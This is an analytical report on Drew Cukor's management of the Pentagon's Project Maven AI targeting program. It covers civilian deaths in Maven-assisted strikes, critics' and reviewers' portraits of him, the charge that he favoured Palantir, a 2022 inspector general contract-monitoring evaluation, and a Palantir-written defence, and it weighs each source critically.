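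Finding more people and vehicles saves civilians only if someone then correctly identifies what was found. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book and earlier NPR reporting, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

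A man named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had finished work at an olive press and were driving home with coffee and pumpkin seeds when helicopters attacked them. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim, and it never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in deciding who was inside. Without the detection, the commander might never have had to make that decision. The Economist's review lists the Baghdadi raid among the operations that used Maven, as evidence of how far the technology had come.

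The Pentagon first publicly connected Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after attacks in Iraq. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped identify the threats. Airwars reports that the strikes may have killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon later admitted to one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student.

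## How have reporters and investigators judged his management?

Katrina Manson has given the fullest account of what it was like to work for Cukor. Her book, *Project Maven* (2026), draws on more than 200 interviews with both insiders and opponents of the program, according to the website of its publisher, W. W. Norton. She told The Wire China that everyone she asked about Maven said she had to speak to Cukor and that he would never speak to her. When he finally agreed, he explained what he had wanted and why, but never gave her operational details. She got those from other people and from documents, so the book is not simply Cukor's version of events.

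At their first meeting, in an empty office café, Cukor stared at Manson and barely let her take notes. She felt she was the one being interviewed. She later found him soft-spoken and willing to answer hard questions, though she compared him to a medium-altitude drone because he liked to start with the context and circle in toward the detail.

His colleagues used "to Cukor" to mean working extremely long hours with great intensity, and "getting Cukor-ed" to mean being told by him to do the same. One person said he was "like a mastermind" in the way he bent the bureaucracy, and the people in it, to his will. Manson writes that people admired and feared him, and that the critics he infuriated were often on his own team.

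Kraus picks out two more descriptions from her book. One person who worked on Maven called Cukor "Elon Musk-esque" and said that even people who hated him saw his brilliance and wanted to learn. An early member of the team called him "a psychopath ... in the best way." Both seem to have meant it mostly as praise.

Manson told Hendrix that Cukor ran software development as if he were still fighting a war, on a timetable that many people around him couldn't understand. Some constantly missed their trains. But some who "sort of hated him at the time" now remember the period as one of the best of their lives, because they were working so hard on something they believed in.

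Their change of heart deserves some weight, but Maven's later success must have contributed to it. If the Pentagon had canceled the program in 2019, the same people might remember the missed trains differently.

Kraus reports that an applicant to the early Maven team, when asked why they wanted to work there, answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population." The team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered the applicant the job. An influential member liked to say, in effect, that people who can't build AI talk about AI ethics instead. He has since said he meant only that he feared badly performing AI more than unethical AI.

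Kraus does not say that Cukor took part in either episode. But Cukor was chief of a small team and set its tone, and the hiring story fits badly with the concern for civilians that he described to Manson.

### Reviewers' doubts about the portrait

Kraus notes that leaders of military projects generally try to control information about them, so readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes got "a curated view of Maven." Outsiders have few ways to check, because the program's budget is classified and reporters have for years been unable to get its records through freedom of information requests.

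Kraus is mostly reassured by Manson's neutral tone and by how often she sets out conflicting perspectives. But a fair-minded writer can still be working from selected material, so tone is not much protection. The range of her sources and the amount of embarrassing detail are better safeguards. If Cukor had been managing his image, he probably would not have chosen to include the references to flying school buses or the psychopath.

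Jon Bateman also lends the book some support. He worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Maven's early period, and the team once briefed him. In his interview with Manson, published as Bateman and Manson, he said the book captured the urgency of the time and the difficulty of knowing where to start. He did not say whether its account of Cukor as a boss was right.

Pollard, a former intelligence officer and counterterrorism contractor, writes in *Guns Don’t Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)* that the research is deep but the "maverick-versus-bureaucrat trope" sometimes shows too clearly, pitting visionaries in the field against "calcified troglodytes in headquarters."

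A story that treats everyone who says no as an obstacle can mislead readers about a manager. The people who got in Cukor's way may have been slow and territorial, but they weren't always mistaken. Some were responsible for cybersecurity or fair contracting, and others were being asked to use software that was wrong more than half the time.

Press accounts readily repeat the trope of a leader fighting a resistant bureaucracy. In *Accelerating the ‘kill chain’* (2026), The Spectator's reviewer writes that vested interests obstructed the team "at every turn," that it could get things done only by breaking the rules, and that Cukor "alienates and inspires in equal measure." Albergotti, who interviewed Cukor, introduces him as the man who "dragged a reluctant defense establishment into the AI age." The reviewers all read the same book, so their agreement about Cukor's character does not independently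 confirm it.

### Did Cukor favor Palantir?

The most serious charge against Cukor's management in Manson's reporting is that he gave Palantir special treatment. In an NPR interview with Manson, *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran*, Mosley (2026) called Cukor one of the company's most powerful advocates inside the government.

There is a fair amount of evidence that Cukor was close to Palantir. He had believed in its software since his time in Afghanistan and apparently always expected the company to win the competition to build Maven Smart System. Manson also established that he spent hours at Palantir on Friday nights, and he advised the company on its reputation in the Pentagon.

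Cukor also influenced Palantir's strategy. Aki Jain, the engineer he had called with his pitch, told Manson that he and everyone else there had been biased against AI until Cukor got him to "revisit his priors."

Palantir benefited greatly from Maven. One member of the Maven team said the program "brought Palantir back to life," and Manson writes that the company arguably owes its rebirth to Cukor. She told The Wire China that people dispute how close Palantir had been to losing its place in the Pentagon. Investors at one point valued Palantir at more than $400 billion.

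Cukor strongly denies the charge, and Manson believes nobody ever upheld an accusation against him. He also turned to Google first for his map, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to steer the work to Palantir from the beginning.

Cukor never went to work for Palantir; he went to a bank instead. Palantir tended to hire from the middle ranks of the military, among people who had used its software near the front, so a retiring colonel who admired the product would have been a natural recruit. His choice counts against the idea that he was helping a future employer, but an official can also favor a company simply because he is sure it is the best.

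Cukor does seem to have been sure, but the charge depends on whether the other competitors had a fair chance, and the public record is too thin to tell. The dates of the Friday visits would help. If he visited during the six months when Palantir was building its pilot against rivals, those rivals could reasonably ask whether he spent as many evenings with them. If he visited after Palantir had won, the visits look more like supervision. Manson did not tell Hendrix which it was, and she said the charge is hard to analyze after the fact. Scores for the competing prototypes would help even more, but none are public.

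The quality of the product is also inconclusive evidence about his management. Manson told Mosley that in 2023 a senior commander who was using Maven Smart System gave it a C-plus, and that several members of the military said they would switch if something better came along. It may still have been the best system available.

Bateman's longer-term worry is that Palantir may now be so central to the Pentagon's work that officials would struggle to hold it to account or replace it. Someone told Manson that "eventually you've just got to pick a horse and ride it." That is a reasonable view for anyone trying to join up dozens of separate systems, but it leaves the Pentagon dependent on the company it picks.

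Cukor thinks Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, is wonderful, but told Manson that some of Karp's public comments about killing were unfortunate. Karp has called Cukor the "founding father of AI targeting."

### What the inspector general examined

The public can read one official investigation of how the Maven team managed its work, *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven*. The Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, carried it out between October 2020 and October 2021 and issued it on January 6, 2022, shortly after Cukor left.

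The inspector general asked whether the Maven team and two Army organizations had monitored Maven's contracts as federal rules require. The evaluation covered five awards made between September 2018 and February 2020: three contracts with ECS Federal, one contract with MORSE Corporation, and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions.

Three offices shared responsibility for overseeing the contractors. A contracting officer at the Army Contracting Command administered the awards and appointed a representative at the Army Research Laboratory to manage them day to day. The contracting officer also named the chief of the Maven team as technical monitor, which made Cukor responsible for verifying that the companies did the technical work they had promised.

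Each contract included a statement of the required work and a plan for inspecting its quality. Developers produced an improved algorithm about every six months. The Maven team inspected the results of each round and sent reports to the Army laboratory's representative, who kept the quality file. The technical monitor, the representative and the contractor also met every week to discuss progress, planned spending and any work that fell short. Maven team members dealt with contractors daily, and the technical monitor and the team's financial manager reviewed all the contracts' financial reports in detail every week.

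The Army laboratory's representative told the inspector general that the technical monitor spent considerable time on the monitoring because few people in the department understood how to develop AI. This supports Manson's picture of an exacting chief with evidence from outside her book. But the representative shared responsibility for the monitoring and so had some interest in making it sound thorough.

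The inspector general concluded that the monitoring had followed the rules and protected the government's interests, but criticized the team for not formally writing down its methods. The team had devised its own measures and procedures as it went, because the Pentagon's existing guidance did not fit AI. If the people who knew the methods left, their successors might monitor less carefully, and other programs would have nothing to copy.

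That weakness is predictable in a program that depended so heavily on one man's drive, and it was easy to fix, at least on paper. The inspector general recommended that the chief formalize the procedures and discussed this with him on October 14, 2021. The team then supplied a description of roles and responsibilities, a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide, which was enough to close the recommendation.

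The inspector general also asked the Pentagon's acquisition office to study whether other programs should adopt Maven's methods. The office agreed but had not completed the study when the evaluation came out. Defense One's *Project Maven Shows Need for Better Acquisition Policies, DOD Watchdog Finds* fairly emphasized this gap in the department's policies. The request for a study suggests that the inspector general did not consider Maven badly run.

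But the inquiry was narrow. The inspector general interviewed people at the Army Contracting Command, the Army Research Laboratory and the Maven team, the three organizations whose work was under review. The rest of the evidence was documents such as work statements, progress reports and invoices. The list of interviews includes no contractors, losing bidders or troops who used the software.

The evaluation did not cover Cukor's treatment of his staff or how companies won their contracts. Monitoring begins after an award, when any favoritism in choosing the winner has already happened. None of the five awards went to Palantir. Redactions hide parts of the evaluation, including much of what each award was for, so we can't rule out that Palantir worked on one as a subcontractor, but nothing in the unredacted text suggests it. The evaluation therefore neither supports the favoritism charge nor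 clears Cukor of it.

### The account from Palantir

In an article published by Fox News on March 21, 2026, Shyam Sankar and Madeline Hart tell a much more dramatic story, in which Cukor's enemies used complaints and investigations to punish him for being too good at his job. Sankar is Palantir's chief technology officer and Hart works on its defense products, so they are defending both an important customer and the terms on which he bought from their company.

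Their argument starts with how the Pentagon pays for things. A new weapon costs a lot to develop and then relatively little to maintain. The department budgeted for software the same way, with a large sum up front and a small one later for patches. But good software keeps changing, and its cost stays fairly flat. Cukor told Congress that it should fund Maven as a product under continuous development. He bought software through "broad agency announcements," a flexible type of contract that counts as research and development, so he could change the product while troops were using it.

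This caused a dispute over ownership. When the government pays for research, it generally expects to own the intellectual property. Cukor thought the vendor should keep its platform and the customer should own whatever was configured on top. So Palantir kept the rights to its core software and gave the government rights to the Maven-specific parts. Companies that built algorithms kept their model weights, the values set in training. Cukor reasoned that no company would work with the Pentagon if it couldn't make money from its product afterward, which matches what he wrote about investors in his 2017 draft.

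Sankar and Hart call the approach correct, and it probably helped attract companies that would otherwise have stayed away. But they also say that firms such as Palantir had already done their research and that the government was buying finished software. If so, someone could object in good faith to buying it under a research contract. They concede that the category "wasn't perfect." Letting a vendor keep the platform also makes that vendor harder to replace. Bateman raises this worry, but Sankar and Hart don't address it.

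According to Sankar and Hart, people filed anonymous complaints against Cukor for nearly all his time at Maven. His boss, the under secretary, received an unsigned five-page letter. The writer accused Cukor of keeping bags of government money at home and buying expensive cars with it, wining and dining people to speed up contracts, using broad agency announcements illegally, and lining up a plush job for himself. The writer also alleged that he ignored rank and was hiding a family of foreigners in his basement. Sankar and Hart write that Cukor had in fact sponsored the legal immigration of foreign mathematicians.

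Cukor denied the allegations and demanded to know who had made them, but the under secretary insisted on a full investigation. An Army officer found that Cukor had not properly enforced rank. The officer lacked the skills to investigate the money and immigration claims and recommended that the Naval Criminal Investigative Service do so. Its investigator visited Cukor's 1,400-square-foot house and found no cash or fancy cars, only a few modest vehicles, each with more than 100,000 miles on it. Cukor's critics then tried to have him retire one rank lower, as a lieutenant colonel, but gave up. As Cukor was leaving, the inspector general told him that the investigations would stay open for years.

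The inspector general's interest in Maven is the only part of this account on the public record. There appears to be no independent account of the letter, the Army officer's inquiry, the visit to the house or the threat to Cukor's rank, and other outlets have only rewritten the excerpt. Manson has remarked that people accused Cukor of favoring Palantir and that nothing came of it, which supports the general claim that he faced accusations. The details come from two Palantir employees and, it seems, largely from Cukor himself.

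Sankar and Hart also misread the 2022 evaluation. They present it as the published outcome of the investigations into Cukor and write that by then "his name was cleared." The inspector general describes it as a "self-initiated" follow-up to a classified November 2019 evaluation of Maven. It covered the monitoring of five awards. As Sankar and Hart say, it contains no finding of fraud, but the inspector general was not investigating allegations about bags of cash.

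They add that Cukor disputes even the criticism about paperwork, and argue that the evaluation supports him because it describes the team's procedures at length. But the inspector general criticized the team for not formalizing its procedures, not for lacking them, and members of Cukor's team agreed during the evaluation that they needed to formalize them.

Their explanation of the complainants' motives is the weakest part. They blame personal vendettas and a Pentagon that drags down anyone who gets ahead. The complainants were anonymous, so nobody can say all of them acted out of spite, though some of the allegations sound malicious, especially the one about the basement. Anonymity also protects people who are afraid of a superior, and by Manson's account, people were afraid of Cukor.

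Cukor does admit to one of the charges. He told Sankar and Hart that some of his captains were willing to tell off a colonel or a general who was wrong. The Army officer thought this created an anti-military climate, while Cukor thought it was how the team got things done. His staff apparently saw little of the trouble it caused him. They were shocked to learn later that he had been under investigation for more than two years, and one engineer called him the "iron dome of Pentagon bullshit," after Israel's missile defense system.
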